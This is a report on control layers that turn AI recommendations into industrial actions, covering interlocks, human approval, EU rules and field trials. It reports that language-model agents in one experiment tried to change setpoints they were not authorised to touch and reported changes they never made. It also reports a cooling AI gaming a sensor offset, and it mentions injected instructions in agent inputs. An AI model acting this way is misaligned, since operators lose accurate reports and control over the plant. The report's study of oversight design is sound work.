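# Control layers that turn AI recommendations into actions: oversight, latency and the risks of automated action

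## How a recommendation becomes an action

A control layer consists of the software, hardware and people between an AI system's recommendation and the equipment it concerns. They check, limit, time and record a proposed action, and can refuse or stop it. A recommendation to open a valve, brake a car, sell a share or restart a server changes nothing until something carries it out, and the design of the control layer largely determines how much harm a bad recommendation can do.

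Process plants, such as refineries, chemical works and water treatment works, had automatic control and protection long before they had AI. Much of the AI they now use only gives advice. Qian Weidong, an engineer at the steel-industry software company Baosight, says in an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Huang Siyu, 2026) that many projects stop at warnings, alerts and suggestions to operators. He expects AI output to start feeding directly into plant control systems next. In the same article, Cui Shan, chairman of the automation company Supcon, says some of its customers' projects have already run continuously for several weeks with human interventions in single digits. Buildings are further behind. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review covering heating, ventilation and air conditioning, still classes autonomous multistep operation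 as research-only.

### What the plant already has

For example, a tank might hold 7 cubic metres of liquid. An alarm sounds at 8 cubic metres, an automatic trip shuts off the inflow at 9, and the tank overflows at 10. An AI recommends a net inflow (inflow minus outflow) of 0.25 cubic metres a minute.

Even without the AI, the tank has a sensor that measures a flow or a level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value it has to hold, and sends a correction to an actuator, which is the valve, motor, breaker or switch that physically changes the process. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this arrangement a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or run physical equipment.

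Regulatory control uses fast, simple loops that move valves and motors to hold setpoints. Supervisory control is the slower layer, human or automatic, that chooses the setpoints. Engineers often nest the loops, so that a controller for a tank's level supplies the setpoint for a second controller that regulates the inflow. According to NIST, cycle times across the two layers range from milliseconds to minutes. In one NIST example, a control centre collects readings from distant sites every 5 or 60 seconds and sends back new setpoints when needed.

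Operators follow all this on screens, where they can change setpoints and adjust the controllers. An alarm signals to the operator that a value has crossed a limit and needs a response. It doesn't operate any equipment, so if the alarm at 8 cubic metres sounds when no one is in the control room, the tank keeps filling.

An interlock is a fixed rule in the equipment that blocks or forces an action in a given state, without a person having to act. For example, a press cannot move while its guard is open, and a pump cannot start while the valve behind it is shut. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, used only to bring the process to a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it alone without harm. When a measurement passes a preset threshold, the system trips the process, or shuts it down automatically, as the tank's trip does at 9 cubic metres. NIST notes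 that such systems historically had no connection to the ordinary controls, but that some modern products combine the two and let them exchange data.

Engineers often place these parts on the Purdue model, which divides an industrial site into numbered levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, regulatory loops and most interlocks at level 1, and the operator screens, alarms and supervisory control of a single process at level 2. Site-wide systems are at level 3, and business networks are at levels 4 and 5. A safety instrumented system sits beside the lowest levels and has its own equipment. In their 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, so a language model that writes setpoints is acting well below its usual levels.

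### From reading the plant to undoing the change

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) describe a South Korean experiment that let language-model agents change setpoints on a working air-handling plant of the kind that dries air for industrial dry rooms. In 14 live runs, the agents had to raise either the temperature of a test chamber or the dew point of the air leaving it (a measure of the air's moisture). They could change only one setpoint in each run, and every command passed through a single piece of code that they did not control. The tank's 0.25 cubic metres a minute would go through the same steps.

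The AI first has to read the state of the process, which for the tank means the level, the flows in and out, and the age of the readings. Sensors can be wrong in ways that people on site are used to. In Joo and Kim's plant, one dew-point sensor reads high and nobody relies on it, while the humidity sensors become unreliable in the dry range where the plant mostly runs. People can also tamper with readings. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI agents that run computer networks, warns that corrupted logs, measurements and alerts can mislead an agent, and that attackers can hide instructions in the tickets and manuals it reads.

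Next, the agent proposes an action, which may be a poor one, or a sensible one that nobody has authorised. Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could change or what its limits were. Of the 61 commands that reached the checking code, 15 named a setpoint the agent was not permitted to change. Eleven of those named the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's notes recommend adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. The agents were acting on the physics of the plant but exceeding their authority. Because they could learn the limits only by having commands refused, the refusals are a poor measure of how often an agent would try something dangerous.

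The check applied a list of plain rules in order. They tested whether the setpoint was on the list for the run, whether the value was within the permitted range, and whether a person had recently changed anything on the plant. They then tested whether the change respected the limits on the size of a single step, on the total change per hour and over the run, and on the waiting time between changes. The code blocked 25 of the 61 commands, including the 15 for the wrong setpoint, 9 that exceeded the cumulative limit and 1 that took too large a step. Companies now sell similar layers. According to Siemens, its *Industrial Artificial Intelligence Orchestration Layer* compares each AI suggestion with the state of the machine, the interlocks, the user's permissions and the plant's rules before the suggestion can reach a programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that runs the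 loops.

A command that passes the check can still be unsafe if the check's model of the plant is wrong or incomplete. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* points out that even a sound check guarantees nothing about conditions that its model leaves out, out-of-date evidence, defects in the checker or an actuator that fails. Designers of self-managing networks commonly describe a control loop as four activities: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. None of the four is a decision on whether the planned action may go ahead. Belter and Głąbowski (2026) make this point in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* about simulated copies of telecom networks, which can predict what an action will do but cannot settle whether to permit it under present conditions. A simulation of the tank might forecast the level perfectly, but someone would still have to decide in advance how close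 to 8 cubic metres is too close.

A command can go to the wrong address, arrive late, or conflict with a command from another source. The rule about recent human changes in Joo and Kim's code guards against conflicts between an agent and an operator using the same controls. AI controllers can also conflict with each other. Belter and Głąbowski describe a case where one controller raises a network's throughput while another cuts its energy use, and the two together degrade the service even though each is reasonable alone.

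After writing a setpoint, the code reads the value back from the controller. A correct read-back shows that the controller holds the new setpoint, but not that the valve moved, because the read-back would be the same if the valve were stuck. Plant operators should not accept the AI's own account in place of the read-back. In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they had never made. In one run, an agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with read-back values. When it twice found the setpoint unchanged, it blamed the plant. Joo and Kim could establish this because the checking code kept its own record of every command, accepted or refused.

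A person or system then has to monitor the result, and plants respond slowly. The chamber's temperature had a time constant of about 3 hours, meaning it took that long to complete roughly two-thirds of its response to a change. In all eight runs that targeted the dew point, it entered its target band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. The temperature reached its target band in four of six runs, taking 57 to 65 minutes. An AI that checks after ten minutes, finds little effect and makes another adjustment can overshoot badly once the earlier changes take effect. Waiting times and cumulative limits are meant to prevent this.

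The last step is to undo the change or stop the AI. After every run, the experimenters' software restored the original setpoint and confirmed it. Restoring a setpoint does not immediately reverse the physical effects of the change. The chamber still has to cool, and liquid that has entered the tank stays there until it drains. Stopping the AI is not enough either, because its last command remains in force. If the AI stops after opening the tank's inlet, the inlet stays open. When the control layer rejects the AI, it therefore needs to move the plant to a safe state or switch to a fallback controller, which is simpler and trusted.

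### Who carries the action out

In advisory mode, the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out, while in closed-loop mode the AI's output goes to the equipment without a person approving each action. ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, moved from advisory to closed-loop mode at its butadiene plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators there had been adjusting two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to hold its liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), written with support from the AI's supplier Yokogawa, describes how engineers trained a model on a simulator and then ran it in advisory mode for six months. During that time, operators reviewed the model's values and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

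ENEOS closed the loop only after that. It put rule-based limits on the AI, kept the existing alarms and interlocks active, and gave operators a way to stop the AI and return to conventional control. The first closed-loop trial, in early 2022, lasted 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product, and the company says the system has been in routine use for more than four years. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the case. This is good evidence that the route can work at one column, but without a count of how often the limits or interlocks took effect, it is unclear which safeguards mattered.

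Several arrangements lie between advice and an unattended closed loop, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing. Under approval before action, the machine prepares the command but does not carry it out until a person approves it. With a veto window, the machine announces the command and carries it out after a set delay unless someone objects. Under supervision afterwards, the machine acts first, and a person later reviews the log or a sample of it. Interlocks and trips can stay in force under all of these arrangements.

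*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, mainly distinguishes approval of each action from what it calls bounded autonomy. It requires the person approving an action to see the evidence and the uncertainty, and to form a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. Under bounded autonomy, a person decides in advance which actions are permitted, can veto or halt them live, and audits a sample later. Only reversible actions with limited consequences can be permitted. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a finer scale based on the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the AI is. The Yokkaichi column supports their argument, since engineers there first had operators enter the model's valve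 settings by hand and later let the model apply them itself.

### Setpoints or valves

Closed loops also differ in how directly they control the plant. The agents in Joo and Kim's experiment wrote setpoints, and the plant's ordinary controllers worked to maintain them. If such an agent fails, the regulatory loop keeps correcting for disturbances and holding the last setpoint it received, even if that setpoint is a bad one.

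The AI at Yokkaichi moves the two valves directly because the standard feedback loops and the plant's model-based control software had not managed them well. No regulatory loop runs underneath, so nothing corrects the valve positions between AI outputs. If the AI stops, the valves stay where they are and the process drifts until the conventional controls or an operator takes over. Direct control also lets the AI behave in ways that people do not recognise. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recounts that during the 35-day trial, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. Yokogawa has since introduced direct control at a larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports that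 several coordinated agents run the plant's unit for stripping acid gases from natural gas. The companies introduced the agents in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to keep its safety functions.

For the tank, the AI could make the same recommendation by giving a flow controller a new setpoint that yields a net inflow of 0.25 cubic metres a minute, or by choosing the valve opening directly and adjusting it as the pressure in the supply pipe changes.

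### Three views and four questions

One view of the control layer is that a person should approve each action before it reaches the equipment. Another is that the AI may act by itself within limits that simpler, trusted machinery enforces. A third is that the protection system must stay separate from the AI, with its own sensors, logic and valves, whatever else the plant lets the AI do.

The disagreement is first about whether there is time to check an action before it causes harm. It is also about whether people can supervise AI as fast as it acts, and whether automatic checks catch harmful actions. When a person and a machine disagree, someone also has to decide which of them has final authority and what would be lost by stopping.

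## The view that a person should approve each action

On this view, an AI's output remains advice until someone who knows the plant has reviewed and approved it. In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand set out much of the case in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, written for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

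Operators often know things that no instrument measures. If an AI recommends filling the tank faster, the operator may know that a contractor is working on the outlet pipe, or that the level gauge has read low since its last repair. The agencies want staff to learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings and their own senses.

Approval also helps settle who is responsible. The agencies hold that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning physical safety that depends on equipment working correctly, and that AI is one more tool they use. If a named operator accepted a command, an investigator knows whom to ask. Without an approver, the supplier, the firm that connected the AI to the plant and the manager who put it in closed-loop mode can each blame the others. The agencies advise owners to assign these roles clearly and to log the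 AI's decisions under an identity distinct from any person's. Approval means little if the operator had no way to judge the command, so the agencies also want operators to ask for outputs that document how the AI reached its decision.

Operators who leave the decisions to an AI may also lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The agencies list keeping people trained for emergencies as a benefit of human involvement. How much practice operators get from approving actions depends on how they do it. During the six-month review at ENEOS, operators typed in the values they accepted, which kept them handling the plant. An operator who only clicks "accept" mostly practises reading a screen and would need separate training to run the column by hand.

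The last argument for approving each action is that problems can grow before operators notice them, which is why the agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control. A person who refuses a bad command to the tank's inlet valve keeps the level from rising, whereas an operator first alerted by the alarm at 8 cubic metres must act before the remaining 2 cubic metres fill.

Some people in the power industry would go further. A contributor to Energy Central, a website for that industry, argues that nobody can definitively audit a large language model or be sure that a fault in it is fixed, since the problem may return in a slightly different form. The contributor concludes that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the main power grid, though staff may use AI in their own work. This argument is a good reason not to rely on the model alone, but a weaker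 reason to reject an AI whose every command has to pass a simpler check that engineers can audit.

### What the 2025 guidance advises

The main recommendation of CISA and ASD's ACSC is to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop", meaning without a person taking part in the decision. Their reasons are safety and latency.

The agencies warn that a model can become less accurate as the plant changes, that its reasoning may be hard to explain, and that it can produce plausible but false information. They advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. This advice does not rule out using a language model to draft a maintenance report or suggest a more efficient setpoint.

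Latency here is the delay that the AI itself adds. A model may be too slow for a plant's strict timing, especially if data have to travel to a distant data centre and back, and the delay matters more when the AI takes part in control. This supports human approval only indirectly, because adding a person to a slow loop makes it slower still. The argument makes sense if conventional controllers keep the fast loops and the AI handles decisions that a person has time to review. In the agencies' worked example, a fictional operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, which leaves staff plenty of time to question a warning.

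The agencies treat AI that updates control logic as a harder case. Control logic is the program that determines how a controller responds to its readings, so a bad change can affect everything the controller does afterwards. The agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in. For the tank, an engineer could make the AI wait for a person whenever the level passes 7.5 cubic metres, whenever a second gauge disagrees with the first, or whenever the tank switches from filling to draining. A person would not approve each action under this arrangement, because the AI would act without approval between those points.

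Owners should also decide in advance when to stop using the AI. The agencies recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's outputs fall below set levels of performance or safety. They also recommend a failsafe that returns the process to traditional automation or manual operation. They give no figures for the thresholds, so each plant has to choose its own. Manual operation is a useful fallback only if someone on shift can still do it, so the argument about practice matters most here.

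The guidance is voluntary, and its advice to "limit" active control is not a ban. The agencies list small predictive models inside local controllers among the established and potential uses of AI. These models detect anomalies, balance loads and maintain a known safe state, and they would be of little use if a person had to approve every output. The agencies' position is therefore more permissive than the Energy Central contributor's.

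### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

The overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it. The overseer must also be able to decide against using the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. A stop button or similar procedure must let the overseer stop the system in a safe state, which takes more than disconnecting the AI.

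None of this requires a person to approve an action beforehand. Article 14 requires this only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Even there, the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A closed-loop controller can therefore comply with Article 14 without anyone approving its individual commands, as long as the person overseeing it can understand, overrule and stop it.

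The article also covers less industrial AI than its wording might suggest. In critical infrastructure, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this to mean that the AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which excludes systems that only improve efficiency or reduce costs. A member state must also have formally identified the company using the system as critical.

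In the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, AI is high-risk if it senses pressure in a water system, adjusts traffic lights or controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, but not if it forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid or predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance. By this standard, a system that sets a waterworks' pumping rates to save electricity is probably outside Article 14, even if a bad setting could flood the works. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so a separate trip on the tank might count against classing its AI as high-risk.

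Lawyers may still argue over that result. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's note on the draft, explains that the Commission counts a system as a safety component either because of its purpose or because its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The pumping system could meet the second test, but the draft's chapter on critical infrastructure covers only systems that perform a safety function.

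The boundary is also unclear where a person makes the final decision. In its examples, the European Commission classes AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not when it detects them for an operator to check, reasoning that it then only enriches the operator's decision. One product could fit both descriptions. Yet the Commission says in the draft guidelines that a provider cannot escape the high-risk category simply by adding a human to the process, because human involvement does not change what the system is for.

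The rules apply to these infrastructure uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the rules in 2026 by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards, on quality management.

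### How plants and engineers build approval in

Plants can often use their existing change management procedure to have a person approve an AI's recommendations. Someone describes the proposed change, the affected engineers review it, an authorised person signs it off, and the plant keeps a record. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend this procedure for AI that only gives advice. It suits proposals to replace a valve or raise a tank's alarm limit, but it would be impractical for valve adjustments made every 15 minutes, as at Yokkaichi.

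Graduated permissions are quicker than having a person approve each action. The AI can do harmless things freely, and a person has to take a more deliberate step as the consequences grow. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant with four permission levels for engineers who program industrial controllers. At the first level, it only gives advice in text. At the second, it writes code on request and displays it in the chat. At the third, the engineer starts a compiler, which translates the code into a form the controller can run and reports any errors. At the fourth, the engineer explicitly confirms that the program should go onto the controller.

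Kersting and Benndorf demonstrated the assistant on a small machine that sorts chrome, red and black metal discs. In their example session, an engineer asks whether there are any blue discs, and the assistant replies that the plant has none. The engineer requests a program for a particular sequence of discs and compiles it, then asks whether a black disc can also take an insert. The engineer then compiles the code again, loads it onto the controller and starts the machine.

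The demonstration supports the argument about context, because the assistant's list of the machine's signals and labels did not describe the physical layout. Kersting and Benndorf had to explain where the magazines of discs stood, which sensor reading meant that a magazine was loaded, and which way the belt ran. Once they had written this down, the model could use it. People keep their advantage longest with facts that nobody has recorded or that have changed recently.

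The demonstration gives less reason to trust the approval itself, because an engineer could confirm deployment knowing little more than that the code compiles. A program that compiles can still push the wrong disc off the belt. Kersting and Benndorf acknowledge that finding out whether a program works correctly takes tests on real hardware or expert review, but neither is one of the four levels. They have tried the assistant on only one machine and have not yet measured how well it performs.

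At the fourth level, the engineer also approves something broader than a single action. The program then moves the machine repeatedly without further consent, so the engineer has to judge how it will behave in situations that have not yet come up.

### Keeping approval for the actions that matter

Supporters say a person need not approve every action, in reply to the objection that approval makes AI too slow to be worth having. In May 2026, CISA (2026) announced further guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, on AI agents that carry out tasks themselves. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want human approval to remain for high-impact actions. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* adds that they want meaningful human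 oversight of irreversible actions too. The agencies also advise organisations to start agents on lower-risk tasks, widen their autonomy as security controls mature, and put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

This would save a great deal of time, and fewer requests should also reduce approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many mostly harmless actions. But someone has to decide which actions count as consequential, and they can't do so from a list of commands alone. Opening the tank's inlet is easy to undo when the tank holds 3 cubic metres but may be impossible to undo in time when it holds 9.5. Small changes can also add up to a large one, which is why Joo and Kim's checking code includes a cumulative limit.

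Urgent actions are harder for supporters to account for. Another contributor to Energy Central expects that utilities will gain the confidence to delegate "routine and time-critical tasks" to AI while operators retain authority. Routine tasks fit the supporters' reply well, but a time-critical task, such as disconnecting part of a grid to save the rest, may be among the most consequential actions, which they would reserve for a person. In a process plant, they can answer that interlocks and trips already take the urgent protective actions without waiting for the AI or its approver, but this covers only the hazards that engineers foresaw when they designed the trips.

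## The view that AI may act within enforced limits

Supporters of this view would let an AI's commands reach the equipment without individual approval, as long as simpler machinery enforces limits on what the AI can do. People still make the important judgements, but mostly beforehand. For the tank, an engineer might let the AI choose any net inflow up to 0.3 cubic metres a minute, but restrict it to draining the tank when the level is above 7.5 cubic metres. A controller can apply that rule to every command, day and night.

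Process plants have made this change before, with advanced process control. This software uses a mathematical model to predict how a process will respond, and adjusts the setpoints of the ordinary control loops accordingly. *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, an article that an AI vendor sponsored in the industrial technology newsletter itotinsider, traces the history. In the 1970s, engineers ran simulations on mainframes for hours and treated the results as advice. By the mid-1980s, computers could propose changes as the plant ran, but most operators overrode them. Trust grew as the models proved reliable, and in the 1990s plants let the software change settings directly, within narrow bounds and on a limited part of the process. Engineers then found that the models gradually stopped matching the plants and needed continual upkeep. It took almost 30 years to reach today's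 practice, in which the software runs around the clock on thousands of units and operators can still override it.

### Google's cooling system

Google went from AI advice to direct AI control of data centre cooling in about two years. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory version, which Google built with its AI company DeepMind. The team trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict a data centre's energy efficiency. Other networks predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit. In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent.

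Operators had to vet each recommendation and carry it out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned from the system, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines rather than fewer. But they found that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work, in effect requesting closed-loop control. One of the operators, Dan Fuenffinger, says in VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018) that automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments "while making fewer mistakes".

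In the closed-loop version, the AI takes a snapshot of the cooling system every five minutes and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It picks the combination that should use the least energy within the safety constraints and sends the commands from the cloud to the data centre. The local control system checks the commands before carrying them out.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, two of which screen commands before they take effect. In the first, the AI estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence, which guards against acting on too little information. The second, two-layer verification, compares the chosen action with constraints written by operators. The local control system then compares it with its own constraints, so an error in one list will not necessarily affect the chillers.

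The other six deal with problems that arise once the AI is in control. Continuous monitoring looks for breaches that the earlier checks missed, and constant communication between cloud and site keeps a lost connection from going unnoticed. If the AI violates a constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state so that a bad command does not stay in force. The switch is smooth because a sudden change of settings could upset the cooling. On-site rules serve as the fallback controller, so the plant remains under control if the AI is lost. Operators can also override the AI at any time, which covers problems that nobody designed a check for.

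Google also confined the AI to a narrow operating range, giving up some energy savings for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range later. Even so, the improvement on past performance, measured as energy used per unit of cooling, rose from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the growing supply of training data, but a comparison with past performance cannot rule out other causes, such as repairs or changes to the equipment. The 40 and 30 percent figures measure different things against different baselines, so the difference between them does not show how much energy saving the narrow range gave up.

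Google does not appear to have published a later figure for the system. *AI cooling optimization* (2026), from Uptime Institute, which sets data-centre standards, still calls the 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the result has also been criticised for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Jim Gao, who co-wrote both of Google's accounts, now runs Phaidra, which sells AI control for data centres, according to Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management*.

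### What happened when the method moved to other buildings

The follow-up project is better documented. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane used a similar algorithm to control two cooling plants, one serving a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to take from a score for their results, in this case the energy used.

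For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load, and left out the two hours after each handover. The AI used 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less at the other site. Those savings are well below Google's, but Trane's controller was a harder baseline to beat than a historical average, because engineers had tuned it before the trial.

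The trial also showed how hard it is to write the limits. The AI controlled 12 settings, subject to 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the measurements that followed. Building managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some of their rules conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action, in which case the rule-based controller took over. Other rules prohibited things that the rule-based controller did itself, and the team relaxed them.

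A limit also depends on the accuracy of the sensor used to check it. In some cases, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the shared water pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The AI learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still satisfy the limit. This saves energy if the pipe's sensor is right, but if that sensor is the faulty one, the water is too warm even though every check passes.

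### The column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials applied the same view to a chemical process. According to Control Global, Yoshiro Sakura told a Yokogawa conference that the company did not want to replace conventional control where it worked. It looked for a process that still needed frequent attention from operators, and found the butadiene column with its two valves. Rain or snow could quickly change the air temperature there. Yokogawa (2022) says that in such conditions experienced operators at many plants have to suspend the automatic controls and change the settings themselves.

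Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and operating data, and trained the AI on it by reinforcement learning. They then ran the AI on past data to see what it would have done when problems occurred, and on live data to see whether veteran operators agreed with its instructions. If they could not explain its behaviour, or the energy benefit was unclear, they trained it further. After the six months in advisory mode, ENEOS let the AI control the plant directly. Besides the rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks, the company had a plan for what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned.

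The 35-day run began on 17 January 2022, about a year and a half into the project. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI kept the column stable for almost a year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Engineers had modified the plant during the shutdown but could keep the same model. This is encouraging, given the upkeep that advanced process control needed, though one set of modifications is a limited test.

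Yokogawa also reports that the AI used 40 percent less steam than manual control. This figure covers only the steam used to hold the column's liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. The comparison is with operators who adjusted valves every 15 minutes and probably left themselves a comfortable margin, not with a well-tuned automatic controller. In September 2026, Sakura said the system had been in use for more than four years without model-related problems. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023, so he must have been counting from the trial.

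### Handing over authority in stages

Google, ENEOS and the developers of advanced process control widened the software's authority step by step. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for AI that controls liquid cooling in data centres, similarly proposes that developers train the AI and its guardrails in simulation, test them on real control hardware, run the AI in shadow mode, and then introduce it gradually. In shadow mode, the AI works out commands from live data, but engineers only log these and compare them with what the existing controller does.

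Shadow mode is safe because the AI's commands have no effect, but for the same reason it cannot show how the plant would have responded to them. Luo and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a model on less than a year of records from the rule-based controller, which rarely varied many of its settings. The model learned to ignore the settings but still predicted energy use well. The researchers discovered the fault only by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing its predictions with what engineers expected. Some relationships remained wrong until they trained the model solely on data from periods when the AI had been in control.

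Advisory mode tests on the real plant only the recommendations that operators accept. Nobody learns what the rejected ones would have done, and those matter most when no operator is there to reject them. A useful record of this stage would therefore include how often operators rejected recommendations, and why. The accounts from Google and from ENEOS and Yokogawa don't include the rejection rate or what result would have kept the AI in advisory mode.

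The first closed-loop period is thus a new experiment, and a narrow operating range limits the harm it can cause. The range matters even more if the AI continues to learn. In the Trane trials, engineers retrained the model every day, and about 5 percent of the time the AI chose a promising action whose result was uncertain, to gather data. Staff were therefore supervising a slightly different model each day, under the same limits.

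The AI's control must also be easy to revoke. At Trane's sites, a rule-based controller ran by default, and the AI could act only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if the AI breached a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to find a permitted action. The people running the trial could also switch the AI off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

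### How far the evidence reaches

Most of this evidence comes from companies that built, sold or bought the systems, and they have much more reason to publish successes than abandoned trials. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) add in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* that the few data centres with specialised AI are reluctant to share results because they fear losing a competitive advantage.

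A university-led trial had more mixed results. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes two controllers that each adjusted the thermostat of an occupied house in Indiana for a month. One used reinforcement learning, and the other used model predictive control, the technique behind much advanced process control. Compared with a constant setpoint, the learning controller saved 20.9 percent of heating energy and the conventional one saved 18.1 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the learning controller ran from 2.6 to 38.3 percent, so the trial does not show that either controller was better.

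The learning controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, once while it was still adapting and twice midway through the month. The researchers had to modify their original method before they could start because it proved unworkable. They estimated that the learning controller would take about six days to set up in another house, compared with nine for the conventional one. Faster setup is a real advantage, but it is different from the large savings that companies advertise.

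Measured savings can also mislead when the AI controls only part of a site. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) cites an earlier review of 80 papers on field trials of advanced heating and cooling control in commercial buildings. Only 34 of the trials controlled a whole building, and none of the other papers explicitly accounted for heat flowing in from neighbouring rooms. In Khabbazi and Kircher's simulated example, a controller seems to save 18 percent on the quarter of the building it runs, but two-thirds of this saving is offset by extra heating next door. Similarly, if the Yokkaichi column now takes more of the plant's waste heat, the true saving depends on whether another unit could have used that heat.

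Both processes also left time to correct mistakes. Google's AI could act every five minutes because the temperature of a large cooling system changes slowly, and Luo and colleagues note that the demand for cooling in a Google data centre is fairly stable. The operators at Yokkaichi had managed with an adjustment every 15 minutes, so the process could presumably tolerate a poor valve position for a minute or two. Neither case provides much evidence about equipment that can do harm in seconds.

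Both AIs also had few outputs. The one at Yokkaichi controlled two valves, and DeepMind's early work adjusted the temperature of the water leaving the cooling towers and the setpoints for chilled water, according to Google's researchers in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018). This objection has weakened since. The oil company ENEOS and its AI supplier, Preferred Networks, announced in *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) that an AI had been running a crude oil distillation unit at the Kawasaki refinery since January 2024. It uses readings from up to 930 sensors, monitors 24 key variables and adjusts 13 valves at once, including when the refinery switches from one crude oil to another. The companies say it is steadier and more efficient than manual operation, but their announcement does not include how often operators have had to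 take over.

In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, only 31 percent of data-centre operators would let a properly trained AI set equipment parameters such as cooling setpoints within predefined ranges, down from 35 percent a year earlier. More of them, 71 percent, would trust it to analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the caution partly to reports of AI errors in other kinds of business. Few respondents have used AI designed for data centres. In *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, Smolaks (2025) considers the efficiency gains from AI cooling control proven, and lists loss of control, opaque decisions and unclear accountability among the common objections.

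### Which lessons carry over

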